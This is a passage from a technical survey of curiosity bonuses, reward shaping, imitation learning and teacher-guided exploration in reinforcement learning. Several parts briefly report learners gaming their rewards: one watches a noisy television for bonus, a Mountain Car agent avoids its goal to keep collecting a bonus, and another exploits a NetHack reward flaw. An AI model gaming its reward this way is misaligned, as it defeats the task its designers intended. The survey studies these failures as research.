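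Forbes and colleagues then proposed *ADOPS*, a correction that leaves most bonuses unchanged. It keeps separate value estimates for the taught and intrinsic rewards. Suppose an action would bring 3 less in taught reward than the current policy and 5 more in intrinsic reward. The bonus would make the learner prefer the worse action, so ADOPS lowers it by slightly more than 2. If the action brought only 2 more in intrinsic reward, ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. ADOPS also raises the bonus for an action that is good for the task but that the learner would otherwise reject because it earns too little intrinsic reward.

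Unlike the total of a potential-based bonus, the total of the corrected bonus can depend on what the learner does. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because ADOPS uses estimates of each action's value in the particular environment. The guarantee is therefore only as good as those estimates. The proof first assumes exact values and an algorithm that never settles on a policy that could be improved by changing one action.

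The best version phased in the correction because the estimates are poor early in training. Over 20 runs each, it scored significantly higher than the unconverted bonus (p = 0.038). This is a modest result from one game, but PBIM and GRM both scored lower than the unconverted bonus there.

### Potentials that include what the learner knows

PBIM takes back the reward for a discovery when the attempt ends, although the learner keeps the knowledge. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to this in *BAMDP Shaping* and make the potential depend on what the learner knows. They use a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP), whose state combines the learner's surroundings with everything it has experienced. The goal is then to optimise a whole learning algorithm, including how it explores.

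Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that yields 21 units of reward per step. Moving to a nearby bush loses 5 units, and there is a 10% chance that the bush yields 150 per step instead of nothing. At γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, and moving to the bush and staying there regardless is worth 280 on average. Checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. An algorithm that compares only fixed policies chooses the weed, because it doesn't account for the option of changing the plan after seeing the bush.

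It overlooks the *value of information*, which is how much more reward the learner can expect because of what it has found out. Many curiosity bonuses stand in for this value, and they go wrong when the two differ, as when a learner keeps earning a bonus for watching a noisy television that teaches it nothing useful.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where *h* and *h′* are the learner's histories before and after a step, never changes which learning algorithm is best. No other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. Information gain nearly has this form, and without discounting it matches exactly, with the learner's certainty as the potential Φ.

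In ordinary training, where a fixed algorithm searches for a policy, the potential also has to be bounded and must never fall. Within an attempt, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, so a policy can gain from the bonus only by raising the potential before the attempt ends. Because the potential never falls and has a ceiling, it eventually has almost no room to rise. From then on, the best policy for the summed reward is at most a small amount ε worse at the task than the task's best policy. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and a designer might stop training before it happens. The proof also assumes attempts of equal length, so if an attempt stops early, the designer has to add the remaining bonuses at its last step.

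Lidayan and colleagues use this result to rewrite curiosity as a sum of two bonuses. The potential for the first is a frozen prediction model's error in the current state, so this bonus attracts the learner to unfamiliar places. The potential for the second depends on history and is the best accuracy the learner's world model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions. The designer can update the frozen model and the test set between batches of attempts, but not during an attempt.

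With either bonus, a learner no longer gains reward by watching the television. The potential in front of it may be high, but the learner gains reward only by arriving and loses it again by staying or leaving. The world model's accuracy can't keep rising there either.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a row of eight states with a random television near the start and a reward at the far end. When the original curiosity bonus had a high enough weight, the learner reliably ended up watching the television. Over 20 runs, a learner with the rewritten bonus found the reward sooner than one with no bonus and kept collecting it. The test shows that the theorem works as intended, but it overstates how much the bonus helps exploration, because the researchers set the frozen model's errors by hand. They chose 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so the potential guided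 the learner towards the goal.

A more demanding test used Mountain Car, where the car has to build up speed by first driving up the slope opposite the goal. The learner receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the goal. When Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, the learner avoided the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential stopped this but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance the car had reached so far, the learner reached the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus. The designer still had to know that distance from the valley floor mattered, because the theorem guarantees that a potential is safe but not that it is useful.

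### Turning the drive down

The simplest alternative is to reduce β to zero before training ends. *Policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) does this on a fixed schedule, so the best policy in the final stage is the best one for the taught reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues set β to reach zero halfway through training. The score rose well at first, dropped sharply as the halfway point approached, and never recovered. The early success probably came from a lower β, since a version of their own method that started with half the usual β also learned faster.

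In a broader test across 61 Atari games, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that learners whose bonus shrank on a schedule outperformed learners with a constant bonus (*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*). The two results are compatible because the taught reward in most Atari games is frequent enough to take over when the bonus shrinks, but in Montezuma's Revenge it is so rare that the learner seems to need the bonus throughout training.

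### Separating the two rewards

Burda and colleagues kept separate value estimates, but this does not protect the task by itself, because their learner still chooses actions by the sum of those estimates. ADOPS uses the separate estimates differently.

A more thorough separation trains two policies. An exploring policy collects experience using both the taught reward and the bonus, and a task policy learns from that experience using only the taught reward. The designer then deploys only the task policy. However, the task policy has to learn from the exploring policy's behaviour. If the exploring policy rarely takes the actions the task policy would take, the data contain little evidence about whether those actions are good.

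One remedy is to penalise the exploring policy for differing from the task policy. Chen and colleagues adapted this idea from Lukas Schäfer and colleagues and tested it on the games where random network distillation normally helps. They scored each method relative to a learner with no bonus.

| Method | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus | 384.57 | 85.57 to 756.69 |
| Constant bonus, taught reward rescaled | 427.08 | 86.53 to 851.52 |
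| Decaying bonus | 383.83 | 84.19 to 753.17 |
| Two policies with a penalty for differing | 1.54 | 1.09 to 2.12 |
| EIPO | 435.56 | 109.45 to 874.88 |

The penalty removed nearly all the benefit of exploring, probably because the task policy has learned almost nothing before it finds a reward, so staying close to that policy means not exploring. The test used an adaptation with one type of bonus, so it doesn't rule out other ways of separating the policies. The intervals for the other four methods overlap almost completely.

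### Admitting the bonus only where the task does not suffer

Chen and colleagues' *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation* (EIPO) also trains two policies, an exploring policy and a task policy. The exploring policy should maximise the sum of taught and built-in rewards, under the constraint that it earns as much taught reward as the best possible policy. The maximum taught reward isn't known in advance, so EIPO compares the exploring policy with the task policy instead.

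The algorithm enforces the constraint with a multiplier α, which is never negative. The exploring policy trains on

(1 + α) × taught reward + intrinsic reward

which is equivalent to a bonus weight β of 1/(1 + α). At α = 0 the two rewards count equally, and at α = 9 the bonus counts for a tenth as much. When the exploring policy earns less taught reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. When it earns more, α falls. The policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's data, which works only if they remain fairly similar.

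Chen and colleagues first used a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Objects appeared in the corridor in new random positions at the start of each attempt, so they kept producing a novelty bonus. They distracted an ordinary curious learner, which did worse than a learner without a bonus, while EIPO did better than both. EIPO's α fell until the learner began to find the goal, between 0.5 and 1 million frames, then rose.

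Across the 61 Atari games, a run with random network distillation had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring a run with no bonus on the same game, about what we would expect if the bonus made no difference overall. For EIPO, the probability was 0.65 against no bonus and 0.59 against the decaying bonus. A fixed schedule can't suit every game. In Carnival, α fell late in training, and the score jumped as the learner began to explore more.

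EIPO has no guarantee comparable to those of the potential-based theorems. If both policies are stuck on the same poor strategy, the exploring policy satisfies the constraint without doing the task well. The gains were also less consistent in a preliminary test with the intrinsic curiosity module, so the initial α and its rate of change may need adjusting for each drive.

### What the guarantees leave open

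Every theorem here is about which policy is best, but the algorithm may not find it. PBIM preserved the optimal policy in Montezuma's Revenge, but the learner never scored. Metoyer's capped reward also failed to help, even though solving the maze earned more reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports a more favourable result on a simulated humanoid robot. Potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, but learning was much less sensitive to their scale than to that of ordinary bonuses, which is useful when a designer doesn't know the right β.

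Methods covered by the theorems also preserve any mistake in the taught reward, such as the one in NetHack that let a hallucinated Oracle count as the real one. EIPO could make it harder for the learner to stop exploiting such a mistake. Once the task policy had learned the trick, an exploring policy that looked for the real Oracle would earn less taught reward, so α would rise and the exploration bonus would count for less relative to the taught reward.

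If a drive changes what people judge while the reward model is still training, it also changes the reward model over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem of Ng and colleagues to describe every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, with rewards learned from data in mind. But such results compare two rewards at a given moment, so they don't cover changes in the model during training. A potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the resulting model, which may differ from the model that people's judgements would have produced without the drive.

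Methods that use the taught reward to control the drive can also make the reward model's errors harder to correct. Suppose the model wrongly gives a low score to a kind of behaviour that no one has judged yet. ADOPS would reduce the bonus for that behaviour and EIPO would raise α, so the learner would be less likely to produce the clips that people could judge to correct the model. A learner with a plain curiosity bonus and no protection for the task might still produce them.

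## What a curious learner takes from demonstrations

A learner that trains on demonstrations often has no other source of reward from a teacher. It has to work out from a record of what the teacher did how to behave in situations the record doesn't cover. Rewarding imitation keeps the learner close to the record, while rewarding novelty draws it away. If a designer adds both rewards, they conflict, and which one prevails depends on the learner's current state.

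*Adversarial imitation* is a common way to turn demonstrations into a reward. A network called the discriminator receives actions, with the states in which they happened, from both the demonstrator and the learner, and trains to tell them apart. Its output D(s, a) is near 1 for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's and near 0 for behaviour that doesn't. The learner earns more as D rises. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, add this to a task reward and a curiosity bonus:

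total reward = task reward + w × log D(s, a) + β × curiosity

The curiosity term is the prediction error of the intrinsic curiosity module, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on imitation.

Suppose D is 0.5 on the demonstrated route, which means the discriminator can't distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's, and 0.05 in a side room. The logarithms are −0.69 and −3.00, so the imitation reward is 2.3w lower per step in the side room. The curiosity bonus for a completely new room is at most β, so it can outweigh imitation there only if β is more than 2.3w. Chen and Xu set β to 0.1w, so the largest possible bonus makes up for a difference of only about 10% in D.

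Near the demonstrated route, the score D can change a lot from one step to the next, and the imitation term determines what the learner does. In the gaps between demonstrations, D may rate all behavior as equally unlike the demonstrator's. The imitation term then gives the learner no direction, however heavily it is weighted, so even a small curiosity bonus can determine where the learner goes.

Chen and Xu tested the method in three mazes with one demonstration each. In the hardest, a maze of four connected rooms, their learner earned an average reward of 0.963, against 0.293 for the same algorithm (PPO) with only the task reward. Removing the imitation term slowed learning in all three mazes, which shows that a demonstration helps a curious learner. They did not report a version without curiosity, so the results don't show whether curiosity helps a learner that already imitates.

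The learner also picked up the demonstrator's style. Chen and Xu showed it one of two routes through an empty maze and used the discriminator's average score to measure how closely it followed that route. The learner scored 0.859 on one route and 0.550 on the other, compared with the demonstrator's 0.910 and 0.586. Learners without demonstrations scored below 0.17 on both. With such a small β, curiosity evidently did not pull the learner off the demonstrated route.

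Similarly, *Think on your feet* (2025), a system for walking robots, uses imitation to make the gait look human and a count bonus to make the robot try a wider range of joint angles.

### Learners that outscore their demonstrator

A perfect imitator can do no better than its demonstrator. Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, wanted a learner that could, and they dropped the reward for resemblance altogether. Their method, GIRIL, first trains a world model on the demonstration alone and then freezes it. The learner's whole reward is the model's error:

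λ ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

Here ŝ′ is the model's prediction of the next game image, s′ is the image that appears, and λ is a scaling constant. The model should predict well where the game looks as it did for the demonstrator, so the learner gets the largest bonus where it looks different. Because the model never trains on the learner's own experience, the bonus doesn't fade with repeated visits.

The demonstrations came from a trained program playing Atari games, and each stopped when the program lost its first life, after 562 to 1,875 steps. GIRIL's results are averages over five runs. For comparison, the table includes VAIL, an adversarial method that limits how much information the discriminator can use.

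| Game | Demonstration (one life) | Demonstrator (full game) | VAIL | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 549 | 993 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 2,864 | 3,202 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 36 | 427 |
| Q\*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 10,862 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 313 | 2,022 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 24,616 | 23,544 |

GIRIL beat the demonstrator in every game, although the margin in Kung Fu Master was only 0.2%. The Seaquest result was fragile. In a variant where the model based its prediction on a blend of the learner's real action and one inferred from the images, the Seaquest score fell to 526 even when the blend was 99.9% real action.

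It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the demonstration. Burda and colleagues had already found that curiosity alone, with no demonstration, produces good scores in many Atari games, and Yu and colleagues did not include a curiosity-only learner in their main comparison. GIRIL's reward, like other bonuses that are never negative, also rewards the learner for staying alive, which favours competent play whatever the demonstrator was trying to do.

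A later method puts the imitation reward back. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, look for the policy π that minimises

max over r of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ] − β × C(π)

J(π_E, r) and J(π, r) are the total rewards that the demonstrator and the learner would earn under a reward function *r*. The maximum selects the reward function under which the learner falls furthest short of the demonstrator. C(π) is the total curiosity bonus from GIRIL's frozen model. Adding C deliberately changes the best policy, which would otherwise be to match the demonstrator.

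Zhao and colleagues combine VAIL's imitation reward, GIRIL's curiosity reward and a state-entropy bonus for covering more of the game in a method called ILDE. They gave it only the first life of a game as a demonstration, cut to a tenth of its length. They tested every part of the method on six Atari games, with ten runs each.

| Rewards in use | Average score (demonstrator = 1) | Games above the demonstrator |
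|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and state entropy | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity and state entropy | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Every combination with curiosity scored at least 3.5 times as much as the demonstrator, and every combination without it scored less than the demonstrator. The imitation reward made much less difference. Adding it to the other two raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33, but adding it to curiosity alone lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. Neither change means much, because the scores varied widely. In Q\*bert, for example, the full method averaged 70,566 with a standard deviation of 75,310.

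These learners can work with very few examples mostly because they depend on them so little. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works when the task rewards seeking novelty. On four simulated robot tasks, which reward novelty-seeking less, it improved on GIRIL only slightly. In Walker2d, which rewards steady walking, it scored 998 and GIRIL scored 997.

### The same error with the opposite sign

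Random network distillation rewards a learner where the trained network fails to copy the frozen one. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, train the network on the demonstrator's states and actions instead of the learner's, then freeze it and reward success:

exp(−σ ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²)

Low error now indicates that the demonstrator did something similar. With σ = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90 and an error of 3 gives 0.05. With a novelty bonus, the rewards for the same errors would be 0.1 and 3.

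GIRIL also measures the error of a network trained only on the demonstrator's data, but it rewards *high* error. The two methods therefore reward nearly opposite things, yet both are forms of imitation learning and both beat adversarial imitation in many of their own tests. Much of this is due to the tasks in those tests. An Atari player usually scores more by getting further than the demonstrator did, while a walking robot that leaves the demonstrated gait usually falls over.

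Wang and colleagues also used a driving simulator, where a car had to avoid obstacles on a straight track after a single human demonstration. All the learners began by copying the demonstrator's actions directly. Over five runs, the car trained with Random Expert Distillation drove an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485, compared with 1,033 for direct copying alone and 795 for adversarial imitation. Random Expert Distillation gave almost no reward for collisions and near-collisions because nothing like them appeared in the demonstration, whereas a bonus for high error would have rewarded those situations most.

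A reward for familiarity has the opposite weakness. It is nearly zero far from anything the demonstrator did, so a learner that starts there has nothing to follow. On two of five simulated robots, Random Expert Distillation, which uses this kind of reward, worked well only when the learner had first copied the demonstrator directly, while adversarial imitation could start from random behaviour. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) also found that Random Expert Distillation did worse when demonstrations were sparse.

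Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, use both signs at once. They train one network on the demonstrator's behaviour and another on the learner's, and combine their errors:

ζ exp(−σ × demonstrator error) − (1 − ζ) exp(−σ × learner error)

The actual errors include a correction based on how often each situation has occurred. The second term penalises what the learner has already done many times, so it works as a novelty bonus. Suppose ζ is 0.9 and treat everything as either fully familiar or fully unfamiliar:

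| | New to the learner | Familiar to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not demonstrated | 0 | −0.1 |

The learner starts in the bottom row, where only novelty makes a difference, so it explores widely. Once it finds behaviour that closely matches the demonstration, it gains far more by staying than by exploring further, because novelty is never worth more than 0.1 here. This also leaves it little reason to try to beat the demonstrator. Li and colleagues report that the method matched expert performance on simulated walking and object-handling tasks and was more stable than adversarial methods.

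### Places the demonstrator avoided on purpose

A demonstration shows what the teacher did but not why the teacher didn't do other things. Suppose a household robot watches someone cook. The cook never touches the hot stove, because it burns, and never opens the pantry, because the recipe needs nothing from it. The discriminator gives both actions a D of 0.05, and both are completely new to the robot. By the earlier arithmetic, the robot tries both if β is above 2.3w and neither if β is below that. No choice of weights makes it open the pantry but avoid the stove. To do that, it needs other information, such as a penalty in the task reward or a further demonstration that it requests.

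The Atari experiments can't reveal this kind of loss because they measure only the score. A learner that broke a rule the demonstrator followed would score just as well if the game didn't deduct points for it.

Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020) tested for it directly in *Show me the Way*. Their maze contains five keys and five doors, and only one key opens one of the doors. The demonstrator, a scripted program, tries the keys in a fixed order and uses the "take" action only when it is standing on a key. They also wrote an unsafe version that uses "take" at every step until it holds a key, to represent a robot trying an action where it might be dangerous. A count bonus and random network distillation gave the two versions equivalent rewards, because both encounter the same number of new things.

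Hussenot and colleagues then learned an exploration drive from the demonstrations themselves. They assume that the demonstrator maximises the known task reward R plus an unknown bonus B, which may depend on everything it has done so far. A network with memory learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, and they treat its scores for the possible actions as estimates Q of long-run value. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the bonus is what remains:

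B = Q(now) − γ Q(next) − R

This bonus was trained on 200 mazes with ten demonstrations each. In other mazes, the bonus was lower for the unsafe version than for the real demonstrator, and also lower for a version that kept dropping the key on the way to the door. A learner that received the bonus solved ten new mazes much faster than one that received a count bonus. A learner with neither bonus soon settled on standing still, because every other action lost it a point.

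However, the learned bonus doesn't distinguish safety rules from the demonstrator's habits. It was also lower for a version that tried the same keys and doors in reverse order, which was equally safe and likely to succeed. This is partly because the method trains the bonus towards a low value for actions the demonstrator did not take. The robot in the kitchen would learn to avoid the pantry as well as the stove.

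### When the teacher is exploring too

Hussenot and colleagues could separate the demonstrator's drive from its goal because they knew the task reward. Inverse reinforcement learning usually lacks this information, and it assumes that the teacher already acts almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are often still learning. Someone may watch films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, and a system that treats every choice as a considered preference will wrongly infer that they like variety.

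The learner with the two places from earlier shows how far wrong this can go if it becomes the teacher. With β = 5, it visits the new place, B, 24 times before settling at A, the only place with a taught reward. An observer sees only the visits, not the rewards, and assumes that the teacher chooses each place with a probability proportional to exp(R). The estimate that best fits the record is then

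R(A) − R(B) = ln(visits to A / visits to B)

| Length of the record | Visits to B | Visits to A | Inferred advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 24 | 6 | −1.39 |
| 48 steps | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 24 | 76 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 steps | 24 | 976 | 3.71 |

The true advantage is 1. After 30 steps, the observer concludes that B is the goal, and a learner trained on this reward would go to B forever. The observer has mistaken the teacher's temporary curiosity for a permanent part of the task. Longer records correct the order, but the inferred advantage then keeps growing with the length of the recording.

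An observer who knows how the teacher explores can draw much better conclusions from the same record. The teacher accepted a bonus of 1.02 for its 24th visit to B and turned down 1.00 for the next, so A's advantage must lie between 1.00 and 1.02. A teacher who went straight to A every time would have shown only that A is better, not by how much. But the estimate depends on how accurately the observer knows the teacher's drive to explore. An observer who believed the bonus weight was 10 would put the advantage at about 2.

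Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove general versions of these points for *bandit* problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Counting choices can rank the options, but estimates of the rewards based on counts alone don't converge on the truth, however long the record. Estimates that use the details of the teacher's algorithm do converge for two standard families of algorithms. Even then, the teacher has to have explored enough. If it chooses an option *n* times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below

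1 / (16√n)

on rewards between 0 and 1. A very efficient teacher tries poor options only about log T times in T rounds, so squaring the length of the record merely doubles the evidence about them.

Some kinds of exploration reveal very little about the rewards. Guo and colleagues describe a teacher that tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best. Its random choices don't depend on the rewards, so an observer learns which option did best but not how much better it was than the others.

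An observer that doesn't know how the teacher explores may be able to learn only which action is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer that knows only that the teacher's average loss, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. In the bandit case, an observer that copies the teacher's previous choice does almost as well as the teacher. But for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some teacher of this kind for which the error per step never shrinks. If the teacher always chooses with probabilities proportional to the exponential of its estimated rewards, and those estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by averaging the teacher's choices. This works because the teacher keeps choosing worse options at a rate that reflects how bad they are.

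Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, suggest recovering the teacher's current beliefs about the rewards instead of the true rewards. They consider teachers that choose an option more often the better they believe it to be, allowing for how uncertain they are. If the observer can estimate the probability of each choice, it can infer how much better the teacher believes one option is than another.

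This works only while the teacher is still undecided. In the version based on the normal distribution, if the observer overestimates a probability by one percentage point, the inferred belief moves by 0.03 of the teacher's own standard deviation for an option the teacher chooses 30% of the time, but by 0.8 for one it chooses 0.1% of the time. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the teacher picks something other than its eventual favourite and both options still have a reasonable chance of being chosen. An observer who assumes an optimal teacher would misread these exploratory choices.

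The recovered beliefs can still be wrong. A teacher who gave up on an option after a few unlucky tries passes on that mistake, and a learner that only imitates will repeat it. A learner with some curiosity might try the option again and find out that it is good.

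## Learners whose drive decides when and whom to imitate

The imitation learners described so far work with whatever demonstrations they receive. A learner can also treat teaching as one of several ways to improve, and use whichever is working best at the moment. In *socially guided intrinsic motivation*, the drive for learning progress determines which goal the learner practises, whether it practises alone or asks for a demonstration, and whom it asks.

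A learner can copy a teacher's movement, which is called *mimicry*, or pursue the teacher's result with any movement it can find, which is called *emulation*. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, illustrate the difference with tennis lessons, where a coach can either guide the pupil's arm through a backhand or ask the pupil to hit the ball to the right corner of the court with any shot.

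An early version, SGIM-D, mixed solo practice with mimicry, but the learner could not choose when it received demonstrations. A robot arm with six joints learned to place the float of a fishing rod anywhere on the water, using movements described by 24 numbers. In *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011), the learner repeats each demonstrated movement a fixed number of times with small variations, and practises goals it chooses itself the rest of the time. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (2018) compares this mixture with random movement, solo practice, pure mimicry and only watching. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) reports that SGIM-D produced more varied results and covered more of the goal space. The human demonstrations helped partly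 because they were easy to generalise from, since they all had much the same shape, scaled to different end positions.

### How SGIM-ACTS chooses

Nguyen and Oudeyer's later algorithm, SGIM-ACTS, gives the learner that choice. It works in short episodes. In each one, the learner picks a goal and a strategy, which is either solo practice or the mimicry or emulation of a particular teacher. It measures how far it lands from the goal before the episode and again afterwards:

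progress = (error before − error after) / (movements tried × size of the goal space)

The algorithm then rescales the result. (Nguyen and Oudeyer print the difference with opposite signs in two places, but clearly mean improvement.) With emulation, the goal is the outcome the teacher demonstrated. With mimicry, it is the goal the learner had already chosen, so copying a movement earns credit only if it brings the learner closer to that goal.

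The learner keeps a separate score for each strategy in each region of the goal space:

interest = average recent progress / cost of the strategy

The cost can represent a teacher's time or willingness to help. Nguyen and Oudeyer set it to 2 for every strategy that involves a teacher and 1 for practising alone, so learning from a teacher scores higher only if it produces more than twice as much progress.

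At first the whole goal space is one region. When a region has collected more than ten attempts with the same strategy, the algorithm tries several random cuts and keeps the one with the highest value of

size of one part × size of the other × difference in interest

This favours cuts that separate fast learning from slow without making either region very small. Over time, the regions become a map of which teacher is useful for which goals.

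The learner chooses its next goal and strategy in one of three ways. In 5% of episodes, it chooses both at random. In 70%, it picks a region and strategy with a probability that rises with their interest, then picks a random goal within that region. In the remaining 25%, it picks the region and strategy the same way but sets a goal close to the one it has done worst on.

Suppose there is only one region and three strategies, with these invented scores:

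| Strategy | Progress | Cost | Interest | Interest above the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 25% |
| Mimicking a teacher | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 75% |
| Emulating the teacher | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities are for the two modes that use interest. In those modes, the least interesting strategy has zero probability because the rule subtracts the lowest interest from every score. Including the random 5%, the learner mimics the teacher in 73% of episodes, practises alone in 25% and emulates the teacher in 2%. If the progress from mimicry later falls to 0.05, its interest drops to 0.025 and solo practice becomes the most interesting strategy, even though the learner still learns more per movement from mimicry.

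### Three teachers and a ball

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the algorithm on a simulated arm with one joint. Seven accelerations and seven durations defined each movement. The arm had to learn to throw a ball to different distances and heights, with a wall in the way, and to place it at different angles. Placing was harder because the arm had to be almost still when it let go.

The learner had three simulated teachers, each a stored set of demonstrations. Teacher 1 could throw the ball, and teacher 2 could place it at any angle. Teacher 3 gave the same demonstrations as teacher 2, but the learner misread two of the accelerations as their opposites. It therefore couldn't mimic teacher 3 properly, though it could still see where the ball ended up and emulate that. The learner had seven strategies in all: mimicking each teacher, emulating each teacher, and practicing alone.

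After 8,000 actions, SGIM-ACTS had a lower error than random movement, solo practice or any strategy with a single teacher. It seldom mimicked teacher 3, but emulated teachers 2 and 3 equally often. It made little use of teacher 1 because it quickly learned to throw without help. Towards the end it concentrated on placing. The share of solo practice rose steadily throughout the run.

The formula should produce that rise, because demonstrations bring less progress once the learner can do most of what they show, and the formula penalizes them twice as heavily. But the penalty of 2 is arbitrary, and a different value would change how soon the learner stops asking. The experiment also involved no real people, who might get tired of being asked or teach differently from one day to the next.

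Nguyen reports that algorithms of this family also cope with a teacher who keeps repeating a few demonstrations, while a learner that picks its strategies at random does worse. A successor, SGIM-PB, can request teaching on how to break a task into subtasks as well as how to do it. Nguyen proposes learning progress, weighted by cost, as a general reward for interacting with teachers. In a method by Kulak and Calinon (2023), the learner instead requests the demonstration expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and in one by Liu and colleagues (2024), it compares the reward it could expect from following each teacher.

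### A robot with two drives and human teachers

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007), in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, had already involved people in a robot's learning. Their robot, Leonardo, learns about a toy box with switches and a lid, and it has two drives. *Novelty* rises after any change in the scene and stays high for longer when the change is rarer. *Mastery* is the robot's average success rate on the tasks it could start from its current situation. When novelty jumps, the robot may create a new task from what just happened, such as making the box green. Low mastery prompts it to practise a task it knows, and low novelty or high mastery prompts it to explore.

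These drives determine what the robot works on. Each task has its own reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and the drives add nothing to that reward, so there is no bonus weight β to tune. A person can suggest an action, name an interesting result, give praise or criticism, or move the box. A suggestion makes the robot more likely to explore but doesn't interrupt it, so the robot may carry on practising something else.

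*Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) compares how the robot Leonardo learned alone and with nine human teachers. The teachers were told to make sure the robot learned to turn a light blue, open the lid and play a song.

| Average | Alone | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching one of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Starting positions, out of five, from which it could open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
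| Actions needed to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 |

With a teacher, the robot learned fewer things but did better at the ones the teacher cared about. None of the nine concentrated on the song, the hardest of the three.

Thomaz and Cakmak found similar gaps with a smaller robot, Junior, which learned what it could do to five objects by poking and grasping them. People gave it many examples of events, such as a box opening, that a systematic search rarely produced. But four of the 14 teachers never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, so they gave no examples of tipping. Junior needed to explore on its own to discover such effects.

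### Goals the learner would not have found

A learner can use learning progress to rank only the goals it already knows about. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters with a simulated robot arm and five blocks. Each goal is an arrangement of the blocks, defined by which blocks are close together and which are stacked on others. About 70,000 arrangements are possible, but a learner practising alone chooses only among those it has already encountered.

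A simulated partner has a map of all the arrangements and a list of the ones the learner has reached. It first proposes an arrangement the learner has reached that is one block move away from a new one. If the learner succeeds, the partner proposes the new one. If the learner then fails, it stores the pair. The learner spends half of its solo episodes rehearsing stored pairs.

Learners without a partner never discovered towers of four or five blocks. They built two separate towers of two by chance, but couldn't learn to build them reliably. With a partner in just 0.1% of episodes, learners had a significantly higher success rate, and with 0.2% they mastered all 11 types of arrangement in the test. Learners with a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes improved faster than those with a partner in every episode. At 20%, the partner had nothing left to propose after about 30% of the training.

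Akakzia and colleagues also tested a learner with a drive in place of the partner. It chose among the 11 types according to its learning progress on each. It did better than a learner that chose at random, but it never mastered all 11.

Here a fixed schedule, not the learner's own drive, decided when the partner was brought in. A rule like the one in SGIM-ACTS might have undervalued the partner, because many proposals ended in failure and helped only after rehearsal. Progress measured from just before such an episode to just after it would have been close to zero. At 0.2%, learners without the rehearsals struggled, so this delayed benefit was evidently a large part of the partner's contribution.

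Several of the same researchers had set out a broader programme in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021). An *autotelic* agent sets its own goals and learns to achieve them using its own learning signals. Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that did this with no regard for people's needs would be useless and might be dangerous, so people should be able to influence which goals an autotelic agent can represent or how it chooses among them.

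They draw on research into how adults teach children to list 19 properties that such teaching requires. They credit the block-stacking learner and its partner with 11 of these and a preliminary form of one more. The missing properties include recognising that someone is trying to teach and working out why the teacher chose a particular lesson. The list includes a tutor's ability to keep a child working on a set goal but has no entry for accepting a prohibition.

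### Teaching that brings no measurable progress

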